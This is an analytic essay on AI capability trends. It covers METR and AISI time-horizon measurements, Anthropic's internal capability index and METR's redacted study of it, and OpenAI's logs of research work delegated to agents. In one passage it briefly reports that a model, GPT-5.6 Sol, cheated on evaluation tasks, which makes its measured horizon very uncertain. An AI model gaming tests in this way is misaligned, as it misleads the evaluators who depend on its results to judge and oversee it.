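Peters, by contrast, found a doubling time of about five months for the whole period. That is as fast as Lyptus's rate since 2024, so by his estimate the trend would not have bent. Lyptus's study deserves more weight because of its experts, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the early part of such graphs. As on METR's graph, the slope there depends on a few weak models and some very short tasks.

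### Mathematics, computer use and driving

For its July 2025 comparison of domains, METR relied almost entirely on published scores from nine existing benchmarks and estimated how long their tasks take people. Thomas Kwa improvised some of these estimates. He timed himself on mathematics questions and assumed that easy, medium and hard programming puzzles take 8, 20 and 40 minutes, based on his practice for job interviews.

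Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and the slope of the success curve. In those cases METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, about 0.6, and found the horizon that would produce the score. The assumed slope affects how fast the horizon appears to grow. If a model's success rate on tasks of one length rises from 50% to 90%, its odds of success rise ninefold, which implies 3.7 doublings of the horizon with a slope of 0.6 but only 1.8 with a slope of 1.2. METR found that the true slope for the programming puzzles was steeper than the assumed one, which made progress look too fast.

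| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, software | about 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's driver-assistance software | – | about 20 months |

The computer-use models were about two years behind, with a trend line of similar steepness. In one study, over 75% of their failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, so the short horizons may partly reflect clumsy tools.

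METR calculated the horizon for driving differently, counting an hour without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task. If failures come at random with an average gap of k minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is exp(−t/k), which falls to one half at t = k ln 2. An average gap of 50 minutes therefore gives a horizon of about 35 minutes. The data on Tesla's system came from a volunteer tracking site, and owners may use the system mainly where they expect it to work. METR thinks Waymo, which doesn't publish comparable figures, is probably far ahead of Tesla.

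For some tasks, length has little effect on how often a model succeeds. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of half an hour to an hour. Extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this is a poor measure of the model's ability because answering questions about a longer video doesn't require many more steps. METR left video out of its main comparison for this reason.

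No domain showed growth slower than exponential. That is moderate evidence against a general slowdown up to early 2025, and it shows that METR's rate since 2024 wasn't peculiar to its own tasks. It is weaker evidence of a bend, because some of the series are short. The series for programming puzzles starts with Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, so it has no earlier slope for comparison. The benchmarks may also be biased towards skills that are about to improve, as Kwa admits METR's own tasks are.

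*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tests METR's method on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people usually solve by programming. It compares METR's S-shaped curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves can differ greatly far from the horizon. On a task four times as long as the horizon, exponential decay predicts 6% success, while METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts 23%. Yet both curves gave similar rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper warns that the values depend on the human baseline and the kind of task, and don't describe a constant property of a model.

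### How independent the suites are

The closest agreement is between METR's doubling time of 4.2 months at 80% success and AISI's 4.7. The two groups wrote their own tasks, timed their own experts and used different token limits, so neither METR's fitting mistake nor its contractors' pay could have affected AISI's data. Similarly, Peters's very different choice of human baseline lowered the horizon about tenfold but still gave a doubling time of a few months.

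But all the groups test largely the same models. If a company happens to release an unusually strong model, it will be above the line in every suite, and you can't tell from a second suite whether the next release will be too. Testing ten models on three suites still gives only ten observations of the trend over time, though the extra suites reduce the error in each one.

The tasks in these suites are also alike. METR's own suite includes cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers to the hacking tasks, as it can for the programming and mathematics ones. If companies' training favours checkable work, all these lines will steepen together even if progress elsewhere doesn't change. The slow improvement in driving, which isn't part of language-model training, shows that the pace can differ by a factor of five or more between fields.

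Agreement about 2026 is weaker than agreement about 2025. Mythos Preview reached the limits of both METR's and AISI's suites in spring 2026, and both groups have few timed human attempts on their longest tasks. The overestimates Barry described at the upper end of METR's measurements could therefore inflate the newest horizons in both suites. AISI's cyber ranges don't have this problem because they don't use human times. They also show a large advance that spring, from a best run of 22 out of 32 steps in February's results to a complete attack in April.

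## Capability indices that include unreleased models

A capability index can still rank models that are too capable for METR's and AISI's task suites to measure. The ECI needs only benchmark scores, so a company can calculate it for its unreleased models. Anthropic does this with its own version, the AECI. On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data, in which the trend line bends a second time, in October 2025.

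### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to thezvi, who quotes the report at length, the data included benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, from which Anthropic excluded the most sensitive topics.

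Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The newest scores belong to three unreleased models. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and without certain models. Rodriguez writes in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that almost every version gave a ratio near two.

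METR's overall judgment allows a wider range than that interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's text, gives the reasons for this caution. The estimate may be too high because the AECI concentrates on checkable tasks, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the AECI has sometimes lagged behind what models achieve in practice. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where benchmark scores have hardly accelerated although models are now solving famous open problems.

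METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess, which is very uncertain, is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without that help. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share must have grown since then. The line since October 2025 would then be straight only if the other causes faded as fast as AI's contribution grew. Otherwise it should still be steepening.

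The published evidence for AI's role is mostly testimony. Researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and that it can't yet make the most important contributions alone. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if AI sped up half of the work on a new model twelvefold and the other half took as long as before, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

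### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the removed material included estimates of how much training had sped up, the division of progress between compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and analysis of several bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its own conclusions depended on that material, which they did.

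Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

Outsiders can therefore examine the slope, but for the 80% they have to trust METR's judgment. They have some reason to trust it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it model access and tokens. According to thezvi, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't confirming its own forecast. But METR says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its staff still disagree about it, so publishing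 everything might not settle the matter.

The study did correct one public statement, the claim in Anthropic's August risk report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, and *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The factor of two matters because Anthropic had promised stronger security and closer monitoring once AI let it make two years of progress in one. In a later filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic acknowledges that it has crossed that threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

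### From index points to task length

Index points have no natural meaning, so forecasters convert them into time horizons. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the usual rule of thumb that, among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Dividing the points gained per year by five gives the number of doublings per year.

At five points per doubling, a rise of 15 points a year doubles the horizon every four months and multiplies it by 8 in a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives a slope of 29 points a year for Anthropic's recent models. At that rate the horizon doubles 5.8 times a year, or about once every two months, which multiplies it by 56. Ho and colleagues' conversion, which uses the 50% horizon, gives about 4.5 points per doubling, so the rule doesn't depend much on the success rate.

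The rule describes an average over models that have both measurements, and it fits even those models only loosely. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have an ECI of 150, but their 50% horizons on TH1.1 are 214 and 320 minutes.

A small error in the rule grows with every point beyond the measured models. If a model scores 15 points above the last reliable measurement, its horizon would be 8 times longer at five points per doubling, 13 times longer at four, and less than 6 times longer at six. The AECI adds another uncertainty because Anthropic computes it separately, so one AECI point may not equal one point on Epoch AI's index.

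The rule is hard to test in this range. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, at 161, six points above Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, so the rule predicts about 28 hours for Sol. METR's estimates for Sol range from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counts the model's cheating, so they neither support nor refute the prediction.

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used the AECI to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. TH1.1 isn't reliable at such lengths, so it can't be used to check this estimate. Naam thinks such figures are far too high for real research work. A time horizon converted from the index also isn't independent evidence of the October bend, because any bend it shows comes from the index.

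### A jump at Claude Mythos, or a steeper slope

The philosopher Toby Ord reads METR's graph differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than Anthropic's earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. When Ord allows the line to jump in level at Mythos, he finds that the new slope is only about 1.4 times the old one. That is below METR's statistical interval but inside its wider range of 1.3 to 3.

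The newest models matter so much here because a faster pace and a one-time jump are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year. A new pace of 29 from October 2025 would put Anthropic 7 points above its old trend by April 2026 and 14 above it by October. A jump of 5 points in April, followed by the old pace, would leave it 5 points above the trend at both dates. The two scenarios differ by only 2 points in April, which is less than the usual error in one model's score, but by 9 in October.

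Most of the models that extend the graph to October are unreleased. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is slightly higher because METR added new internal models. These models help much more to rule out a one-time jump followed by a return to the old slope, since such a return would eventually have lowered the estimate.

The three unreleased models are not quite independent observations. dprkay, a forum user who had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways, noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models. dprkay infers that each shares an underlying model with the public model of the same date. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

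dprkay's own fit combines a jump at Mythos with a change of slope, and it matches the data well.

| What the fit assumes | New slope as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| METR: a change of slope in October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| Haiku 5.5 report: no data from the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| dprkay: a jump and a change of slope at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay: a jump at Mythos, a change of slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |
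| Ord: allowance for a one-off jump at Mythos | 1.4 |

The ten-week delay allows for the time researchers need to make use of a better model. dprkay's fits compare the new slope with everything before Mythos, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but none shows a return to the old pace. Ord's jump removes more than half of the acceleration, but not all of it.

Public scores give the jump some support. If Anthropic's pace had doubled in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.7, released 70 days after Claude Opus 4.6, should have scored more than 5 points higher on Epoch AI's scale. It scored 1 point higher. From Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the rate was 14 points a year. Mythos was far above Opus 4.7 at about the same date, and the size of its training run explains this more easily than faster research does. The Opus models then seem to have caught up. dprkay's line without any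 Mythos models climbs by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line, perhaps because Anthropic can train smaller models on the larger one's output. Catching up can make the line climb faster only until it meets the Mythos line.

METR's finding about compute is consistent with a jump, as dprkay points out. It may mean only that training compute is growing no faster than before. A company can keep to a steady trend in compute and still divide it unevenly among models, with modest training runs for some and a very large one for Mythos, and the scores would then rise in steps.

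The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores aren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic let it publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris may well be right, but readers can't weigh unpublished evidence against the fits in the table. dprkay's estimate is near 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 only recently, but dprkay acknowledges that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

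### Whether growing inputs explain it

Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that a faster increase in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

On an index like the AECI, steady exponential growth in money and staff should give a straight line, so the line bends only if inputs grow faster than before. METR has ruled out faster growth for training compute, one of the largest inputs, and had thought a large acceleration unlikely for this reason. Research has diminishing returns, so with compute on its old trend, something else would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one.

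Hiring is one possible cause of the acceleration. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, one called it the biggest factor and another counted it among the two biggest, according to dprkay. A third preferred a factor unrelated to AI, which Anthropic removed from the report. According to Rodriguez, METR's answer is that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

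The two accounts may also overlap. If Anthropic pays for more AI agents, an economist can count that as spending, and METR can count the result as AI's contribution. The accounts would still differ on what happens when spending growth slows. If better models are causing the gain, each generation speeds up the next even on a flat budget, whereas a gain from spending would fade.

### OpenAI's internal index

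OpenAI also tracks its progress with an internal version of the ECI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of OpenAI's November report on its own research, reports a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's figure for the public frontier is 14 points a year since late 2024. By the rule of thumb, these rates correspond to doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months.

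OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, well below the 90% that METR estimates for Anthropic. Over 14 months the difference is less than 3 points, about the margin of error on a single recent model. OpenAI's public models also improved at a steady rate on Epoch AI's scale, gaining about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 16.5 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

This counts against the claim that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily. In October, the median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. If such use nearly doubles the pace of progress, OpenAI's index should show it too. Perhaps OpenAI's other sources of progress slowed meanwhile, Anthropic's agents were better at research, or AI contributed less at Anthropic than METR believes.

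OpenAI has published another internal series, which does bend. It shows the perplexity of models before the training that turns them into assistants. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, describes almost no change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, followed by a large improvement from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2 and a further one to an unreleased model.

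thezvi takes this as more evidence of acceleration. But from 2023 to late 2025, while perplexity was nearly flat, OpenAI's models improved a great deal through reasoning and other later training. The index combines both kinds of progress, so it can keep a steady slope if one speeds up as the other slows. Ord suspects that the shape of the perplexity graph is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens during the period, which can alter the scores, and it admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of unseen text.

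### How one company's line can bend alone

The industry's frontier at any date is the best score of any company, so the line for a company that falls behind and then catches up will bend even if the frontier is straight. This happened to Anthropic in Epoch AI's public scores. Claude 3 Opus held the record in February 2024 and Claude Fable 5 took it in June 2026, so Anthropic's line starts and ends at the same points as the industry's.

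| | February 2024 | Before October 2025 | June 2026 | First slope | Second slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best public Anthropic model | 126.5 (Claude 3 Opus) | 146.9 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 13 points a year | 22 points a year |
| Best public model of any company | 126.5 (Claude 3 Opus) | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 16 points a year | 15 points a year |

Anthropic's slope rises by a factor of 1.7, the same as in the Haiku 5.5 report, while the industry's falls slightly. The whole difference arises because Anthropic trailed by 3 points in the autumn of 2025. The calculation uses so few models that a single one can change the result considerably. If Anthropic's line ended with Claude Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days before Fable 5, its second slope would be 16 points a year and the factor would be 1.3.

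METR similarly found that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against the company's own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks than its rivals had. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

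Anthropic's faster progress is real, but the fact that it was catching up weakens the case for extending the line. A company that is behind can hire people who know what worked elsewhere and copy methods that rivals have published, but neither helps once it is in front.

The industry's trend line can also bend when no single company's does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this happening with AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the growth rate of the total rose as Anthropic's share increased.

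Capability scores should behave similarly if Anthropic keeps both its lead and its new pace. If it gains 29 points a year from June 2026, against the industry's 15, it would be 7 points ahead of the old frontier trend within six months, more than twice the margin of error on Fable 5's score. Once Anthropic released models that good, Epoch AI's public line would have to bend too. If the line still rises by 14 or 15 points a year through 2027 while Anthropic keeps releasing its best models, catching up and a one-off jump at Mythos will explain the 2026 figures better than a lasting change of pace.

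## Records of real research work inside AI companies

AI companies keep logs of the work their own researchers hand to agents. Every task in these logs is something a researcher wanted done. The measures so far are weaker in this respect, because they all rely on tasks that somebody wrote as a test or benchmark. But nobody controls which tasks enter the logs or times a person on them, and the published success rates cover only 2026. The logs can't show whether the trend bent in 2024 or in October 2025. They do give an indication of the current pace on AI research itself, the work that matters most for any further acceleration.

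### How OpenAI scores delegated work

In a post of 6 September 2026, OpenAI analysed tasks from its researchers' sessions with coding agents. It counted anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI agent classified the sessions, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, as a proxy for difficulty. It scored only tasks whose outcomes it could establish, and its monthly chart omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of the length groups.

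In that post, a task could count as a success even if a person had helped the agent. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded on 60% of all tasks of that length, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help.

The 18 November post reports unaided success. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI updated its method for the comparison between March and October, so the two posts don't form one series. Joining September's success rates to November's could show a fall caused only by the stricter definition of success.

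Both posts rely on estimated human times and on judgments of whether the work succeeded. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably tilts the sample towards work that is easy to check, a bias METR's data also has. Some successes may not be real. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that seem finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

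### The rise from March to October

OpenAI estimates that agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

October's agents succeeded on 35% of the longer tasks, while March's agents had succeeded on 23% of tasks half as long. If the tasks in each group stayed about equally hard, the length of task at which agents succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. This comparison does not depend on a fitted curve.

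The success rate is much lower than METR's graph suggests. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should complete 83% of tasks that take just under three hours, rather than 46%, even if its success curve is as shallow as Claude Opus 4.5's.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with those in TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some rows are broad categories and others are single activities, so they may overlap.

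| Kind of work | Unaided success, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

The range from 25% to 79% is wider than the difference between March and October. Some of that range probably reflects features of real work that METR's task suite mostly lacks. Witkin quotes METR's statement that few of its tasks involve using a limited resource efficiently. Launching a training run, however, uses computing time that other people want.

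Human time is also a weaker guide to difficulty in these records than in METR's suite, because the work varies in kind. Watching a training run for problems may take a person all afternoon without being hard, while a short change to the code that serves a model can break something elsewhere.

OpenAI has some evidence of progress that doesn't depend on its classifier. Posts to one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help have declined. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one has stopped holding them. These declines fit the high success rate on technical questions, but they don't give a doubling time, because nobody knows how long the questions people no longer ask would have taken to answer.

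### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Ramez Naam made the sceptical case about recursive self-improvement in a September essay for the newsletter Noahpinion. In November he compared the company data with the forecasts. He estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

The Google figure comes from a chart Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam describes the chart as very similar to OpenAI's, except that it covers only one period, so it provides a second measurement of the level but doesn't show how it changes over time. The two companies' figures also aren't quite comparable, because Naam raised OpenAI's to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools, and doesn't mention adjusting Google's in this way.

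Naam converts scores on the capability index into 80% horizons. These benchmark-based horizons are 33 times his real-work figure for OpenAI and 41 times his real-work figure for Google, which implies roughly nine and six hours. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, real work trails the benchmarks by about 20 months. METR's figures give nearly the same lag, since o3 had an 80% horizon of 20 minutes in April 2025. Naam grants that exponential growth soon closes even a hundredfold gap. A forecaster who accepted Naam's levels for real work but kept the benchmark trend would only move each date a year or two later.

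His second claim is therefore more important. He says the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict, so the gap is widening.

This would be hard to see in only four months. If the doubling time is four months, the horizon is forecast to double just once in that period. With a success curve as shallow as OpenAI's was in October, one doubling would raise agents' success rate on tasks at the old 80% horizon to only about 86%. OpenAI's September rule allowed data points based on as few as 50 sessions, and with 50 sessions the standard error on an 80% success rate is almost six percentage points. The groups may well have been much larger, but changes in what researchers asked for could also have moved the rate by six percentage points.

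METR's 80% series is another reason for caution, because its apparent slowdown in 2025 didn't last.

### One set of figures, two growth rates

The March and October figures can support either fast or slow growth, depending on the success rate used. Fitting an S-shaped curve like METR's to each month's two results shows this most clearly.

On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range from two to four hours is the geometric midpoint, 2.83 hours or 170 minutes. The middle of the range from four to eight hours is 339 minutes, exactly one doubling later. The slope b is the drop in the logarithm of the odds over that doubling. For March,

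b = ln(0.23/0.77) − ln(0.13/0.87) = −1.21 + 1.90 = 0.69

The log-odds of success are −1.21 at 170 minutes and zero at the 50% horizon. They fall by 0.69 with each doubling of task length, so the horizon is 1.21/0.69, or 1.74, doublings shorter than 170 minutes, which is 51 minutes. The same calculation for October gives a slope of 0.46 and a 50% horizon of 133 minutes. The horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of five months.

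Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% means raising the odds fourfold, which requires halving the task length ln 4/b times. In March that was two halvings, so the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, or 13 minutes. By October the curve was shallower and it took three halvings, so the 80% horizon was an eighth of 133 minutes, or about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon rose by just 30%, a doubling time of around 19 months.

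It can be true both that the agents' horizon doubles every five months and that it has hardly moved, because the agents improved a lot on tasks of several hours, which they used to fail nearly always, but by this calculation hardly at all on tasks of a few minutes.

The arithmetic is rough, especially at 80%. Neither group of tasks had a success rate close to 80%, and the October estimate is less than an eighth of the task length in the nearer group. If October's 35% were 32%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and if it were 38%, six or seven minutes. The five-month doubling time is also uncertain, because changing March's 23% by three points in either direction gives anything from three to eight months.

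Small errors in OpenAI's estimates could have produced the flattening. A curve with the same slope in both months, about 0.58, would predict 22% and 14% for March and 47% and 34% for October, all within 1.5 percentage points of OpenAI's estimates. With that slope, the 80% horizon would have quadrupled, from 7 minutes to 28, and both horizons would have doubled every three and a half months. OpenAI's four percentages fit this explanation almost as well as the one in which the 80% horizon did not change.

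Results on shorter tasks can distinguish between them, because agents succeed on those tasks about 80% of the time. The separate curves predict that success rose from 46% to 63% on one-hour tasks, but only from 77% to 81% on 15-minute tasks. The curves cross at about eight minutes, and below that they predict that October's agents do worse than March's. It would be strange for better models to do worse on the same tasks, which suggests that either the curve has the wrong shape for short tasks or the tasks changed.

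Naam's figure is a partial check because he worked from OpenAI's charts, which also cover shorter tasks. His 80% horizon was below 16 minutes before he raised it to allow for bad requests. The separate October curve makes no such allowance and gives 16 minutes, so it slightly overestimates success on short tasks. The shared slope gives 28 minutes, which is further off. This favours a shallow curve in October, and so Naam's reading of the level. It doesn't confirm that the curve was steeper in March, as slow growth at 80% requires.

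### What researchers choose to delegate

One objection to Naam is that researchers ask for harder things as the models improve. If they always gave agents tasks with an even chance of success, the success rate would stay at 50% however good the models became. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human removes only part of this effect, because two tasks that each take three hours can differ greatly in difficulty.

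OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports a similar change among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who submitted at least one task that would take a human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This change in delegation moves requests from the shorter groups into the longer ones, but it isn't evidence that the tasks within a group became harder.

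The amount of use is better evidence for that. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an elevenfold increase in running time, to 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. Someone with four agents loses little by trying a request that will probably fail, whereas someone who uses one agent occasionally is more likely to save it for work it can do. The average quality of requests would naturally fall as a result, which would hide some of the models' progress.

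Changes in delegation can also exaggerate progress. Researchers learn what agents are good at, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate, along with stronger models, could explain part of the rise. OpenAI's September post makes this plausible. In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, all kinds of work had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, the two activities with the highest success rates in the November data.

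A shift of that kind can greatly change the overall success rate. Suppose researchers at first delegated only code for serving models, which succeeded 25% of the time, and later devoted two-fifths of their requests to monitoring, which succeeded 79% of the time. The overall rate would rise from 25% to about 46% with no improvement in any model. The real shift was surely smaller, and the September data count tokens for tasks of all lengths, not requests of two to four hours. But a shift like this could have produced part of the rise.

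An increase in monitoring tasks could also help explain the flattening. If people need hours to watch a training run, monitoring tasks will mostly fall in the groups of longer tasks. More of them would raise success in those groups without affecting the groups of tasks that take a few minutes, so the 50% horizon would grow while the 80% horizon stayed where it was.

So changes in what people delegate don't clearly favour either side. OpenAI's figures would understate progress if requests got harder, but overstate it, at least at 50%, if easy kinds of work made up a growing share. Keeping a sample of March's requests, with the files as they were, and giving them to October's agents would separate the two effects. Failing that, a success rate for each kind of work in each month would remove much of the uncertainty.

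Anthropic's measure of its own research depends even more on how much work researchers delegate to AI. The company says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI says that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude. The share would have risen if Anthropic's researchers had handed over more work that Claude could already do, even with no change in its ability. OpenAI's success rate would not have risen for that reason alone, so the two percentages can't be joined in one trend.

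None of these logs contains much information about choosing what to research. High-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote up to August, and researchers interviewed for the November post still criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex helped produce key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra.

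### Requests that no agent could fulfil

Some requests fail because the researcher left out a necessary detail, asked for a result the data can't provide, or pointed the agent to a broken tool. METR removes tasks with such flaws from its suite when it finds them, but they remain in a log of real work.

Impossible requests affect the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one. If one request in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and the measured 80% horizon could never grow beyond the shortest tasks. The effect increases as models improve, because impossible requests become a larger share of the remaining failures. A constant share of impossible requests can therefore make progress at 80% look slower than it is.

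The table shows how much this changes the two-group calculation. In the last two rows, the horizons describe success on the requests that were possible.

| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests possible, separate slopes | 51 to 133 min | 13 to 16 min | 19 months |
| All requests possible, one shared slope | 37 to 150 min | 7 to 28 min | 3.5 months |
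| 10% impossible, separate slopes | 60 to 181 min | 15 to 26 min | 9 months |
| 20% impossible, separate slopes | 72 to 248 min | 19 to 44 min | 6 months |

Agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks, so bad requests can make up little more than 20% of that kind of work. Researchers may well write vaguer requests for other kinds. Even if the share is 20%, the 80% horizon in October is only 44 minutes, far short of the nine hours that the benchmarks imply. Bad requests could therefore explain much of the slow growth but only a small part of the shortfall from the benchmarks.

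Naam has already made an allowance of this kind and still gets 16 minutes. He says the size of the allowance doesn't change his overall conclusions much. His result is below the 26 minutes in the third row, so either his allowance was smaller than 10% or agents do worse on short tasks than the two-group curve predicts.

People also disagree about what the measure is for. Lee observes that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and that goals may change during the work. A good colleague would ask, but an agent that asks a sensible question and gets an answer may not count as having succeeded unaided, even though nothing went wrong. Naam is right to count much of the failure if we want to know whether agents can replace researchers, because coping with vague requests is part of the job. But a constant supply of bad requests is noise that hides growth if we want to know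 whether the models' abilities are growing as fast as before.

### Whose working hours

Most of the gap in level may come from how task length is measured. METR uses the time newcomers take, while OpenAI's researchers know their own projects. Naam mentions a gap of up to tenfold between METR's times and those of an expert in the exact area, and Kwa and colleagues found a gap of 5 to 18 times on METR's own code.

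If OpenAI's estimates refer to an insider's time, its horizons need to be multiplied by a similar factor before they are compared with METR's. A tenfold correction reduces Naam's gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about 3-fold and 4-fold. At the 50% level, a larger correction could close the gap. The rough October horizon of 133 minutes becomes 11 hours if insiders are five times faster and 40 hours if they are 18 times faster. METR's newest suite reportedly gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of one working week, which is also 40 hours.

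The correction applies only if the estimates are for how long an insider would take. OpenAI's September post refers only to the time "a human" would take. Johnston and colleagues, who also estimated human times for Codex requests, specify an experienced person, but that person could still be a newcomer. If the estimates are for newcomers, no correction would be needed, and real work would be as far behind the benchmarks as Naam says.

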